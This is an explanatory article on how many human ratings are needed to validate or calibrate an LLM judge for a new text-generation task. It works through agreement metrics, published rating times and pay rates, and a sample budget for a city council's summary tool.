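# The cost of human ratings for generated text, and how many are needed to calibrate an LLM judge on a new task

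## What human labels are used for when a judge meets a new task

Developers have long asked people to rate generated text, but this is slow and costs money. Since about 2023, many teams have therefore done most of their scoring with an LLM judge, a large language model prompted or trained to score generated text. The judge costs little per text, but a team can't know in advance how closely its scores will match people's on a new task. The number of human scores the team needs depends on their use. It needs some to measure how well the judge matches people, and more if it wants to improve that match.

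Suppose a city council's staff have built a tool that condenses about 3,000 planning reports a month into one-paragraph summaries. Nobody has rated any of the summaries yet, and the budget covers about 600 ratings.

### Items, ratings and labels

An item is one generated text together with the input it was generated from, in this case a summary and its planning report. A rating is one score that one person gives one item on one question. A label is the human score that the team treats as the target for that item on that question, often the mean of several people's ratings.

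The number of ratings can be much larger than the number of labels or items. If three people rate 50 summaries on four qualities, they produce 50 × 3 × 4 = 600 ratings, which average into 200 labels on 50 items. Someone who reports success with "50 labels" might mean 50 items and all 600 ratings. Under the same plan, 50 single ratings would fully cover only four summaries. Published figures can differ in the same way. Li, Li and Tan (2025) count 30 human evaluations in *HypoEval*, which amount to 360 ratings on one of their datasets.

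That dataset comes from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), and much of the research on judges uses it. Five crowdworkers and three experts each scored the same 1,600 news summaries on coherence (whether the sentences build into an organised whole), consistency (whether the source supports every statement), fluency (whether the individual sentences are well formed) and relevance (whether the summary includes the important content). That makes 12,800 completed forms and 51,200 ratings. Separate scores like these are called aspect-level ratings. A holistic rating is a single score for overall quality. With holistic ratings, the council could use its 600 ratings to cover 200 summaries instead of 50, but it wouldn't learn what was wrong with the bad ones.

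Aspect-level ratings are more common, but researchers do not agree on which aspects to rate. Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022), in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, cite a review of 165 papers that found 204 named qualities, which reduced to 71 distinct ones. "Fluency" alone had 15 different meanings, and more than half of the questions came with no definition. The answer format is more settled. Most studies use a Likert scale, a short row of ordered options usually numbered 1 to 5. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk* (2021) surveyed papers on open-ended text generation and found that the most common design used five points and three raters per text. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) reviewed 135 papers and found several departures from good practice in how they used these scales. Most people average the ratings, a practice that has long been criticized. A mean assumes that the steps between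 options are equal, but nothing ensures that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

A label also depends on who did the rating. Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between their experts' average scores and their crowdworkers'. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, ran one judge on the same summaries and got an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd. The crowdworkers agreed with each other rather well (about 0.62 between one worker and the rest), so carelessness seems an unlikely explanation. Their scores varied with the source article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. The experts had also seen one another's first-round scores before finalizing their own, so the two panels differed in procedure as well as in people. Before it buys any ratings, the council should therefore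 decide whether planning officers or residents are the readers who matter.

### How a judge arrives at a score

The best-known method is *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023). The developer writes a prompt that describes the task and defines one aspect of quality. The model expands this into a list of evaluation steps. It then receives the prompt, the steps, the source and the summary, and fills in a form with a score from 1 to 5.

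Taken at face value, that number is crude. Models tend to return whole numbers and to favour one of them, often 3, so many items tie. Liu and colleagues instead weight each possible score by the probability that the model assigns to it:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

If the model puts probability 0.1 on a 2, 0.5 on a 3, 0.3 on a 4 and 0.1 on a 5, the item's score is the probability-weighted average, 3.4. The weighting separates items that would otherwise tie, but it does not calibrate the judge to human ratings, so a judge's 3.4 may not mean the same thing as a planning officer's 3.4.

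### Measuring agreement

Suppose the council has labels for five summaries and tries two judges on them. Judge B, a deliberately extreme example, gives every summary the same score.

| Summary | Human label | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.7 |

Judge A puts the summaries in exactly the right order and scores each of them one point too high. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

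r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The formula uses only each score's distance from the mean of its own side, judge or human, so a constant offset drops out and Judge A gets a 1. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. Kendall correlation counts the pairs of items that both sides put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs (tied scores need an adjustment). Judge A also gets 1 on both of these. If it had swapped the top two summaries, nine of the ten pairs would still agree, giving a Kendall of 0.8 and a Spearman of 0.9. All three are versions of the judge–human correlation, written ρ.

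Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the judge's score and the human label. It is 1.0 point for Judge A and 0.8 for Judge B. Judge B has the lower error even though it cannot tell a good summary from a bad one, which is a good reason never to report the error alone.

Many decisions turn on a threshold, and for those the usual measure is chance-corrected agreement. Say the council publishes any summary scoring 3 or more. People would pass two of the five and Judge A would pass four; they agree on three summaries out of five, or 0.6. Two raters passing items at those rates would agree by luck 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 of the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the judge fills:

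κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.6 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.29

So one judge has a perfect correlation but a poor kappa on the same five items. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea behind kappa to more than two raters and to ordered scales, where small disagreements count less than large ones.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score a great deal. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on a standard set of paired chatbot answers and found that 85% raw agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because with two equally common verdicts, chance agreement would be 50% and the kappa would be 0.70. The raw figure excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them.

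*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) reports several measures for a judge of German law exams, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient by a constant amount can still have a high Pearson correlation. Its judge reached a Pearson correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60 on pass or fail. Comparing measures can also show why raters disagree. If they only use different parts of the scale, alpha will be low and Spearman high. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, looked for that pattern among three LLM judges and found alpha and Spearman nearly identical, so the judges disagreed about which outputs were better.

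Comparing a judge's agreement with a pooled human label to the agreement between two people can also mislead. Pooling removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so the judge has an easier target. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that on items picked because the panel disagreed, even a human in the judge's role can appear to beat the panel under this comparison. Its alternative is to treat the judge as one more rater and average its agreement with each person.

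### What "unreliable" can mean

People who call a judge unreliable may have any of four complaints in mind, and the remedies differ.

A judge's average mark may match the human average even when its ranking is wrong, so checking only the averages can miss the problem. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a marker who should award 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 but awards them in reverse. The mean and spread are exactly right, but the Spearman correlation is −1. On real physics essays, showing the models example essays with marks attached moved their average mark close to the human one, while the rank correlation stayed near zero. The human marks were themselves noisy, so the low correlation can't be attributed entirely to the models.

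A judge's absolute scores may be wrong while its ranking holds, as with Judge A. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) often found this pattern. Judges gave high scores on the same metrics as people did, but the absolute values differed. Yeadon and colleagues induced this by giving the models false solutions to structured physics questions, which moved the marks away from the human ones but preserved their order. The error is acceptable if the council only wants to find the worst fifty summaries each month for rewriting, but not if it publishes every summary that scores above 3.

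Or the measurement may be unstable, so that another sample of labels would have given a different result. Suppose the council finds ρ = 0.5 on 50 summaries. Yeadon and colleagues calculate a standard interval for correlations by converting ρ to z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)], adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and converting both results back. The council's interval runs from 0.26 to 0.68, so the judge could be nearly useless or fairly good.

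The last complaint is false confidence in a comparison, and it's the one I would expect to do most damage unnoticed.

Say the council wants to compare the tool with summaries that staff write by hand. If the judge scores both a point too high, the difference between them is still correct. If it scores the tool's summaries a point too high and the staff's only 0.3 too high, the comparison favours the tool by 0.7 of a point, and judging thousands more summaries narrows the error bar without removing that bias. Liu and colleagues may have seen this happen. Their judge gave higher average scores to summaries by GPT-3.5 than to those by freelance writers, even where human judges had preferred the writer's. Those human judges barely agreed with one another (an alpha of 0.07), so it is hard to say how much of the judge's preference was bias. A judge can also be consistent but biased. Norman and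 colleagues found two that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly while clearly favouring answers in one position on the page.

### Adaptation, correction and validation

Human labels can be used to change how the judge scores (adaptation), adjust its scores afterwards (correction), or measure how well it agrees with people (validation). The term "calibration" covers both adaptation and correction.

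Adaptation changes the judge's rubric, examples, metric weights or parameters. In HypoEval, a language model reads labelled items and summaries of earlier research, then proposes detailed rubrics. The judge scores the labelled items under each rubric, and the system keeps the five rubrics whose scores correlate best with the labels. The final score is the average over those five. *Dr-CiK* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, rewrote each judge's prompt until the judge was at least as strict as the majority of human reviewers. If the council's judge ranks summaries badly, it needs this kind of adaptation.

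Score correction learns a map from the judge's raw scores to the human scale without changing the judge. For Judge A, the map subtracts one from each score. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) matches whole distributions. If 30% of the judge's scores are 4 or lower and 30% of the human labels are 3 or lower, a judge's 4 becomes a 3. A map that never reverses the order of two scores cannot fix a bad ranking, and across the paper's methods and datasets, the median Spearman correlation was 0.494 both before and after correction.

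Sometimes only the overall average needs to be accurate, and human labels are used for bias correction. If the judge gives this month's 3,000 summaries an average of 4.1, and on a random labelled sample it scores 0.6 higher on average than people do, the council can report 3.5. For pass-or-fail verdicts, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the labels to estimate how often the judge passes what people pass and fails what people fail, then adjusts the overall pass rate. For some combinations of judge quality and true pass rate, the adjusted rate is more precise than an estimate from human ratings alone.

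These uses need different numbers of labels because they estimate different things. If the gap between the judge's score and the human label has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across items, twenty labelled summaries are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.35 points either way, which may well be enough for bias correction. With the same twenty summaries, a measured ρ of 0.5 could plausibly reflect a true value anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77, which is too wide a range for validation. Adaptation has no comparably simple formula, since the number of labels needed depends on how many alternatives are being compared and how much they differ.

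The council also cannot save money by using the same labels to tune the judge and to test it. Suppose it tries twenty prompts, each with a true ρ of 0.5, and keeps the one that does best on twenty labelled summaries. If the prompts' errors were independent, the winner would show a correlation of around 0.75 on those summaries. Real prompts for one model make similar mistakes, so the inflation would be smaller, but the measured correlation would still be too high. A fair test requires a held-out set of labelled items that played no part in the tuning. Summaries of the same planning report should all go in the same set.

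*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) counts the labels used for fitting and validation against one limited pool. The council's pool is 50 summaries. If it tunes on 20 and tests on 30, a measured ρ of 0.5 has a confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.73. Narrowing that interval requires either tuning on fewer summaries or paying for more ratings.

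## Recorded times and payments for human evaluation

More ratings mean a bigger bill, and most of it comes from one multiplication:

cost = items × raters per item × time per item × hourly pay + fixed costs

Time per item is the time one person takes to read the input and output and answer every question about them. The council's 600 ratings come from 150 sittings, since three people each give four scores to each of 50 summaries. Asking one question instead of four would cut the cost by less than three quarters, because the rater would still have to read the planning report.

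The fixed costs cover writing guidelines, recruiting raters, and training them. Payment for work that the team later discards grows with the number of ratings, but it belongs with these overheads because it produces no usable labels.

Each new task means paying again for ratings, guidelines and training. The rating software can be reused, and the same raters may be able to continue. If the council later adds summaries of licensing applications, it can probably keep its interface and some of its raters, but it will have to decide what makes these new summaries good and explain that to every rater.

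Guidelines can add a cost per item when each item needs its own. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote separate scoring rubrics for individual patient cases. They spent 919 hours over five months to produce 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, that is $29.50 per rubric and about $92,000 in total. A language model wrote rubrics for about two cents each, but these prices don't measure whether its rubrics were as good.

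### General raters

The cleanest timings come from *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which logged 32 professional annotators as they compared pairs of chatbot replies. Choosing the better reply, or calling a tie, took 56 to 57 seconds on average. The annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained their reasoning aloud, which took another 275 to 309 seconds, about five times as long. When a model predicted one person's choices from examples, adding that person's explanations raised its accuracy by 1.6 points on one task and 3.6 on the other.

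The median choice took 47 to 48 seconds, less than the average, which a few slow items pulled up. Many studies publish only medians, but the total bill depends on the average. A team that budgeted from these medians would need about a fifth more money than it expected.

In *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023), ten students and GPT-4 scored chatbot answers on skills such as factuality and completeness. The students took 258 seconds and cost $1.30 per query, while GPT-4 took about 2 seconds and cost $0.06. If a planning summary took as long to rate as one of these queries, one person would need 215 hours to rate the council's 3,000 monthly summaries. This would cost $3,900, compared with $180 for GPT-4.

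A query may mean a whole screen, though. Each screen showed answers from four chatbots, and the students scored each answer on about three skills. If so, a single score cost about 11 cents and took 21 seconds. Each student would then have spent a little over four hours rating 60 screens. For a job this small, the one-hour tutorial would have taken up nearly a fifth of their total time.

A written comment costs about as much as a screenful of scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), who tested how chatbots use advice while solving problems, estimated that a person takes 96 seconds to comment on one step, which came to $90 per 100 comments at US wages. They estimated that using GPT-4 instead would cost about 7% as much, close to the 5% implied by Ye and colleagues' prices.

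Crowdworkers can be much cheaper. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, earned $1.50 for reading a document and rating six summaries of it on four scales, or about 6 cents a score. One of the six was a decoy made of sentences from an unrelated document to catch people who weren't reading, so a sixth of the money went on quality control. Five people rated each summary, and the study then removed outliers. Complete ratings for all 240 documents would have produced 7,200 sets of scores, but 6,360 remained, which suggests a loss of about 12%.

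The recorded time was 13.5 minutes per job, which put pay at $6.67 an hour. The workers told the researchers that they kept up to 25 jobs open in separate browser tabs, so some of those minutes were idle and the real hourly rate was probably higher. He et al., by contrast, removed every pause longer than 30 seconds, so their times measure effort well but underestimate the hours an employer would have to pay for.

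### Doctors, lawyers and translators

Specialists charge more per hour, and they often take longer as well.

For *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023) hired people with medical training through the freelance site Upwork. A sample based on one clinical trial took 15 to 20 minutes, and a sample that combined several trials took 10 to 15. Three workers were paid a little more than $3,700 in total. Each task had its own three raters, so this total may cover only the first task, in which case it paid for 300 completed forms at about $12 each.

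Physicians took a similar time to evaluate summaries of hospital records. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), seven physicians evaluated 779 summaries. The median evaluation, including reading the patient notes, took 10.9 minutes for junior physicians and 9.8 for senior ones. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly on the 48 summaries used to compare them. That sample is too small to prove that junior physicians evaluate as well as senior ones, but the result gives no reason to pay more for senior physicians.

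*JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports that physicians in Japan received about 860,000 yen for writing and reviewing 80 test cases, or roughly 10,750 yen an hour (about $72 at 150 yen to the dollar). The plan allowed 15 minutes for each review, or about 2,700 yen. The project spent $60 on commercial AI models, not counting the 43 hours it ran its main judge on its own hardware. *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

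Rates for legal work vary even more. *LexPilot* (2026) paid two Chinese legal experts $15 an hour. Each checked 800 short consultations in 15 hours, or about 68 seconds and 28 cents per consultation. In Korea, *KoBLEX* (2025) paid each expert about $75 to revise 20 question-and-answer items and evaluate 60 more. Its team estimated that this took 2.5 hours, which works out to $30 an hour. *DLawBench* (2026) paid the equivalent of $40 to $60 an hour for legal experts to validate its data and judges, and $25 to $40 an hour for annotation.

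Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, put the highest price on evaluators' time. They collected 3,069 judgements of legal documents from lawyers and valued the work at $48,500, or about $16 per judgement. Much of the work was unpaid, so the total is an estimate of what the time was worth. It values lawyers from partner firms at $1,000 an hour and lawyers recruited through a data company at $125. The total depends heavily on these rates and on the method, since comparing two documents took less than half as long as scoring against a rubric.

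A low price per item can be hard to interpret without knowing how long each item took. *CaseGen* (2025) paid three qualified legal experts $0.21 per example, for a total of $385.20. Each example consisted of an input, a generated legal document and a reference version. At LexPilot's rate of $15 an hour, $0.21 pays for 50 seconds, so the experts must have either read very quickly or earned less than $15 an hour.

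Translation, by contrast, has detailed times but few prices. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) re-rated English-to-Russian translations from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. WMT's own raters had marked errors and given a score from 0 to 100, spending a median of 34 seconds on each translated segment, usually a paragraph. The team's in-house raters followed almost the same procedure and took 2.46 minutes per segment. Thirteen professional translators, selected through tests and interviews, used a more detailed procedure and took 6.31 minutes.

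The slower raters also marked more errors. WMT's raters marked 0.65 per segment, the in-house raters 3.34 and the professionals 4.66. Their overall scores separated the eight translation systems more clearly too, into two, six and seven statistically distinct groups respectively. This is the best evidence here that more expensive ratings can be better, but nobody independently checked whether the extra errors were real, and a clearer ranking isn't necessarily more correct. The professionals also differed from the in-house raters in both training and procedure, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain between those two groups came from expertise.

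*Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports even longer times, again for English to Russian. Professional translators spent a median of 14 minutes per segment and less specialised assessors spent 5 minutes, compared with about 68 seconds for WMT's raters in 2025. Everyone had first attended a session to discuss worked examples and difficult cases.

### Why some items take longer

Longer texts take longer to rate, on average. Popov and colleagues' data include four kinds of text. The lengths below are the token count for each kind (tokens are words or pieces of words) divided by its number of segments.

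| Text type | Tokens per segment | In-house raters, median minutes | Professional translators, median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 18 | 1.80 | 3.84 |
| Literary | 40 | 2.88 | 8.93 |
| News | 53 | 3.57 | 14.39 |
| Speech | 75 | 3.53 | 12.76 |

News took the professionals longer than speech even though its segments were shorter, so length can't be the whole explanation.

For individual items it explains very little. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, fitted a straight line to the times from a translation evaluation:

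estimated time = 33.7 + 0.15 × source length

The estimates based on length had a correlation of only 0.24 with the real times, so length accounted for about 6% of the variation. The line used for the estimates starts at 33.7 seconds, but some three-word items took less than ten seconds, and items of several sentences could take more than three minutes.

Difficulty predicted rating time slightly better, with a correlation of 0.33. Zouhar and colleagues called an item hard if many systems' translations of it scored low on automatic metrics. The correlation is still weak, but rating fifty summaries chosen for their difficulty will probably cost more than rating fifty random ones.

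The number of questions can affect rating time more than the length of the input. Raters in Shaib and colleagues' study finished multi-trial samples sooner than single-trial ones, although the multi-trial inputs were about five times as long (1,452 tokens against 293). The multi-trial form had six prompts, while the single-trial form had eleven about a technical summary and a similar set about a plain-language version. Different people did the two tasks, so some of the gap may come from the raters, but an extra page of questions clearly adds time.

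Expertise has no consistent effect on speed. The professional translators were slower than the assessors, perhaps because they noticed more, while the senior physicians were slightly faster than the junior ones. A team can't assume that specialists will work fast enough to offset their higher hourly rate.

### Costs missing from the records

Almost none of these studies report the cost of the researchers' own work. Lai and colleagues wrote a tutorial for their raters, with example ratings and explanations that they revised several times, and designed the attention checks and the rules for removing outliers. The $1.50 excludes this work, which a company or a council would have to pay someone to do.

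Some of the published times were not measured. JHealthBench-L planned for 60 minutes per case, and KoBLEX estimated 2.5 hours. If the work took longer, the actual hourly pay was lower than stated.

Teams also choose whether to publish their costs. Those that paid badly have a reason not to, so published pay rates may be higher than typical ones. Published times may also be longer than typical, if teams report time mainly when the work was unusually slow or expensive.

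None of the studies collected ratings of the same items from comparable people at different rates of pay, so they can't show how higher pay affects rating quality. They mostly compare groups that differ in training, instructions and time pressure as well as pay.

### A budget for the council

The council can now estimate the cost of its 600 ratings using either crowdworkers or freelance planning specialists. Either option requires 150 usable sittings, plus 24 hours of staff time at $40 an hour to write guidelines, recruit raters and check the results.

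The 15 crowdworkers earn $15 an hour and take five minutes per summary, slightly longer than Ye and colleagues' students took per query. Each gets half an hour of paid training. The council discards 12% of their work, as Lai and colleagues seem to have done, so it needs 171 sittings to keep 150. The platform adds a 20% fee to everything the council pays them.

The three specialists each earn $60 an hour, the top of DLawBench's range, and take ten minutes per summary, like the physicians. Each gets two hours of paid training. The council hires them directly and keeps all their work.

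| Cost | Crowdworkers | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 150 usable sittings | $188 | $1,500 |
| Discarded sittings | $26 | $0 |
| Training | $113 | $360 |
| Platform fee | $65 | $0 |
| Council staff | $960 | $960 |
| **Total** | **$1,352** | **$2,820** |

The specialists' ratings cost eight times as much as the crowdworkers', but using specialists only about doubles the cost of the whole project, because staff time makes up most of the cost when crowdworkers do the rating. If the council left out its own staff costs, as most published figures do, crowdworkers would seem to save a much larger share of the total than they do. Crowdworkers may also be the wrong raters, if they disagree with experts as much as those in Fabbri and colleagues' study did.

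The reading time is the least certain assumption. Planning reports can run to dozens of pages, and if a specialist needs 30 minutes instead of ten, the sittings alone cost $4,500. It would be worth paying a few people to do a timed trial on ten summaries before setting the budget.

Once the guidelines and training are in place, another 50 summaries would cost about $257 with crowdworkers or $1,500 with specialists. If the council used all its labels for validation and measured ρ = 0.5, going from 50 summaries to 100 would narrow the confidence interval from 0.26–0.68 to 0.34–0.63.

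## Experiments comparing overall scores with aspect scores

The council budgeted for every rater to answer four questions about every summary. Asking for one overall score instead would let the same money cover more summaries, but with less detail about each. Each rater would also have to decide how much a wrong date matters compared with a clumsy sentence.

Four aspect scores are worth the extra time only if raters judge each aspect separately. A rater who dislikes a summary's style may also mark down its accuracy without checking it. Because of this halo effect, the council may pay for four scores that provide little more information than one.

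### Evidence from essay marking

Language teachers were choosing between overall (holistic) and aspect (analytic) scores long before anyone used a model to write summaries. *Can GPT-4 do L2 analytic assessment?* (Bannò, Vydana and colleagues, 2024) cites White (1984) for the claim that holistic marking saves time in scoring and in training raters, Xi (2007) for its lower mental effort, and Weigle (2002) for its higher agreement between raters. It also cites Weigle and Xi for the main objection, that raters may weight the qualities differently and nobody can tell this from the score. Analytic marking gives learners more useful feedback, but Engelhard (1994) described the halo effect in it, and Lee and colleagues (2009) found that the separate scores may be redundant.

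*Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking* (Barkaoui, 2007) gives the agreement claim some direct support. Four teachers in Tunisia marked 24 essays by learners of English, first on a holistic scale and then on a multiple-trait scale, and agreed more on the holistic one. Four teachers is a very small sample, and they all used the scales in the same order. The order probably doesn't explain the result, though, because practice should have improved agreement on the second scale.

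Barkaoui also had the teachers think aloud while marking some of the essays, and found that they worked in similar ways with both scales. The main source of variation was differences between the teachers. A team that switches scales but keeps untrained raters may gain little.

Schools need more from marks than agreement. In *Writing evaluation*, Bacha (2001) applied both holistic and analytic scoring to final exam essays at the Lebanese American University, where the marks helped decide which students moved up. Bacha concluded that the programme would benefit from more analytic measures, even if holistic ones are quicker.

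### What a halo costs

Part of the appeal of four scores is that their errors can cancel out. Suppose every score contains a random error with variance σ², and the errors that one rater makes on different aspects of the same item have a correlation of r. The average of k aspect scores then has an error variance of

σ² × [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

Averaging four aspect scores removes 75% of the error variance if their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), but only 15% if a strong halo effect correlates them (r = 0.8).

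Random error in the labels also makes a judge look worse than it is. The correlation that a team observes is the judge's correlation with true quality, multiplied by the square root of the share of label variance that reflects true quality. Take a judge whose correlation with true quality is 0.7, and raters whose error variance is as large as the real variation between items. Against single holistic ratings the judge would show about 0.49. Against the average of four aspect ratings it would show 0.63 without a halo and 0.51 with a strong one. (This assumes that the average and the holistic score measure the same underlying quality, which they may not.)

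A badly written summary is often bad in several ways, so high correlations between aspect scores don't prove a halo effect. The council could test for one by having different people score different aspects of a few summaries. If coherence and consistency correlate at 0.8 when one person scores both, but at 0.4 when two people score one each, the halo effect probably explains the difference. The test is expensive because both people have to read the planning report.

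Some questionnaires are worded so that their questions are likely to overlap. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts scored 200 text conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. They used four questionnaires, some existing and some new, with 21 questions in total. One questionnaire has separate questions on whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen.

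The team measured overlap with the variance inflation factor:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in one aspect's scores that the other aspects predict, so a VIF above 10 means that they predict more than 90% of it. The VIF was above 10 for eight of the nine questions on this questionnaire, and for all three on another, which asks about empathy, relevance and fluency. The experts' overall impressions may have influenced their scores for each aspect (a halo effect), or the qualities may really go together. Either way, most of the extra questions added very little information.

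### Ranking instead of scoring

Raters can also rank several versions of a text instead of scoring them. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) compared ranking with scoring from 1 to 7. Raters judged the coherence and repetition of four machine summaries and one reference summary for each of 100 news articles. Each study collected 1,500 judgements from 60 crowdworkers, with three workers judging each summary.

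| Krippendorff's alpha | Scores from 1 to 7 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Repetition | 0.27 | 0.18 |

They also recorded working time and checked how much each method needed to reproduce the full study's results. Ranking needed less time for coherence, and scoring needed less for repetition, at least on small budgets. Scoring probably did better on repetition because most summaries had little of it. Most of the repetition scores were 7s, but the ranking task allowed no ties, so people had to choose an arbitrary order. A short pilot would show the council whether its summaries differ enough on an aspect to be worth ranking.

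The average scores of the five systems were very stable despite these low alphas. When Steen and Markert split each study into halves with no raters or articles in common, the two halves' system averages correlated at 0.91 or more. Errors on single summaries cancel out over hundreds of judgements. This is less reassuring for a team calibrating a judge to score individual summaries, because the team needs good labels for each summary.

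They found that, for comparing systems, collecting one judgement each on more summaries works better than collecting repeated judgements on fewer. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (Thorleiksdóttir, Renggli and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result from a simulation in which raters pick the better of two models' outputs. Identifying the better model with 99.9% confidence took an average of 338 choices with one rater per pair and 866 with seven raters voting on each pair. The seven votes made each verdict more accurate, but not by enough to make up for the extra choices per pair. With one rater per pair, halving the typical gap between the models raised the number of choices needed to 1,440.

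But using too few raters overall is risky. Steen and Markert simulated studies of equally good systems in which the same three raters judged everything. Standard significance tests found a difference about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. If one rater likes a system's style, that preference affects their scores for all 100 documents, and the tests wrongly treat it as 100 independent pieces of evidence.

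Ranking doesn't suit the council very well. The council has only one summary of each planning report, so it would have to generate more versions or ask people to compare summaries of different reports. Rankings also can't show whether the best version is good enough to publish.

### Checking facts and errors one at a time

Raters can disagree widely when they give a long text a single overall score. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) split summaries of about 200 words into units of roughly a clause each. Three freelancers marked whether the source supported each unit, and a summary's score was the share of supported units. Three other people gave each of the same 120 summaries a single score for faithfulness. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters averaged 14.0 for the single scores and 7.8 for the unit-based ones.

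Some of this improvement is automatic, because averaging many yes-or-no answers smooths out individual mistakes. The spread could also shrink if the unit-based scores bunched together. In a second, more convincing test, Krishna and colleagues repeatedly resampled the raters to see how much automatic metrics' correlations with human scores depended on who did the rating. On summaries of biomedical papers, the average uncertainty in these correlations was 0.35 with single scores and 0.15 with unit-based scores. Unit-based labels would directly benefit a team validating a judge.

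Raters took a median of 41 seconds per unit, but 116 seconds per unit for the first five, while they were still getting to know the source. A 24-word summary had two or three units, so a 227-word one would have about 24 and take about 17 minutes. Checking a random half of the units kept the summaries in nearly the same order (a Kendall correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores) but raised the spread between raters by 30–40%. This wouldn't halve the cost, because almost all the raters said they needed to read the whole source. Automatic highlighting of the relevant passages didn't save time overall.

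Unit checks can also show whether a summary left out something important. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) listed the facts, or "atomic content units", in a human-written reference summary of each article. Crowdworkers then checked which of these facts appeared in each machine summary, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.76. When workers from the same pool read the article and scored from 1 to 5 how well a summary covered it, alpha was only 0.22.

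The figure is low because workers who were supposed to judge coverage seem to have rewarded longer summaries. Their coverage scores had a correlation of 0.88 with summary length, and almost none (−0.09) with a fact-based score adjusted for length. The team also asked workers to score the summaries without seeing the article, and across 12 systems these scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those from workers who did see it. A holistic score can therefore have its own halo effect, which is hard to notice without a second measure.

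The choice of human score can change which automatic evaluator looks good. ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with a reference. In the same study, its Kendall correlation with human scores across systems was 0.84 when people compared the summaries with the reference, and −0.21 when they compared them with the article. Tuning a judge to one of these sets of scores could make it agree less with the other.

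Atomic units depend on a reference that contains the right facts, and someone has to write the list of units. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues wrote about 21,800 units themselves, as part of more than 150 hours of in-house annotation. They could use each list to score eight or twelve systems, but the council would use each list for only one summary. It would do better to check the summary's own claims, as in *LongEval*, and ask a separate question about omissions.

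Translation researchers have looked for a cheaper way to mark errors than Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters mark every error and choose its category and severity. A formula then subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) dropped the categories. Raters mark errors as major or minor, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100.

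One experiment compared MQM with Error Span Annotation, using 28 raters and English-to-German translations. The raters' median times per segment averaged 49 seconds for MQM and 34 seconds for Error Span Annotation. The MQM specialists also earned twice as much per hour, so each segment cost nearly three times as much to rate with MQM. Each method ordered 94.9% of system pairs the same way as an earlier, high-quality MQM evaluation.

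Agreement between groups of raters was also higher with Error Span Annotation, the simpler method, than with MQM (a Pearson correlation of 0.48 against 0.28), although the two MQM groups had used different software. When raters repeated the work two months later, their consistency was higher with Error Span Annotation as measured by Pearson correlation (0.40 against 0.19) but lower as measured by Kendall correlation (0.15 against 0.21).

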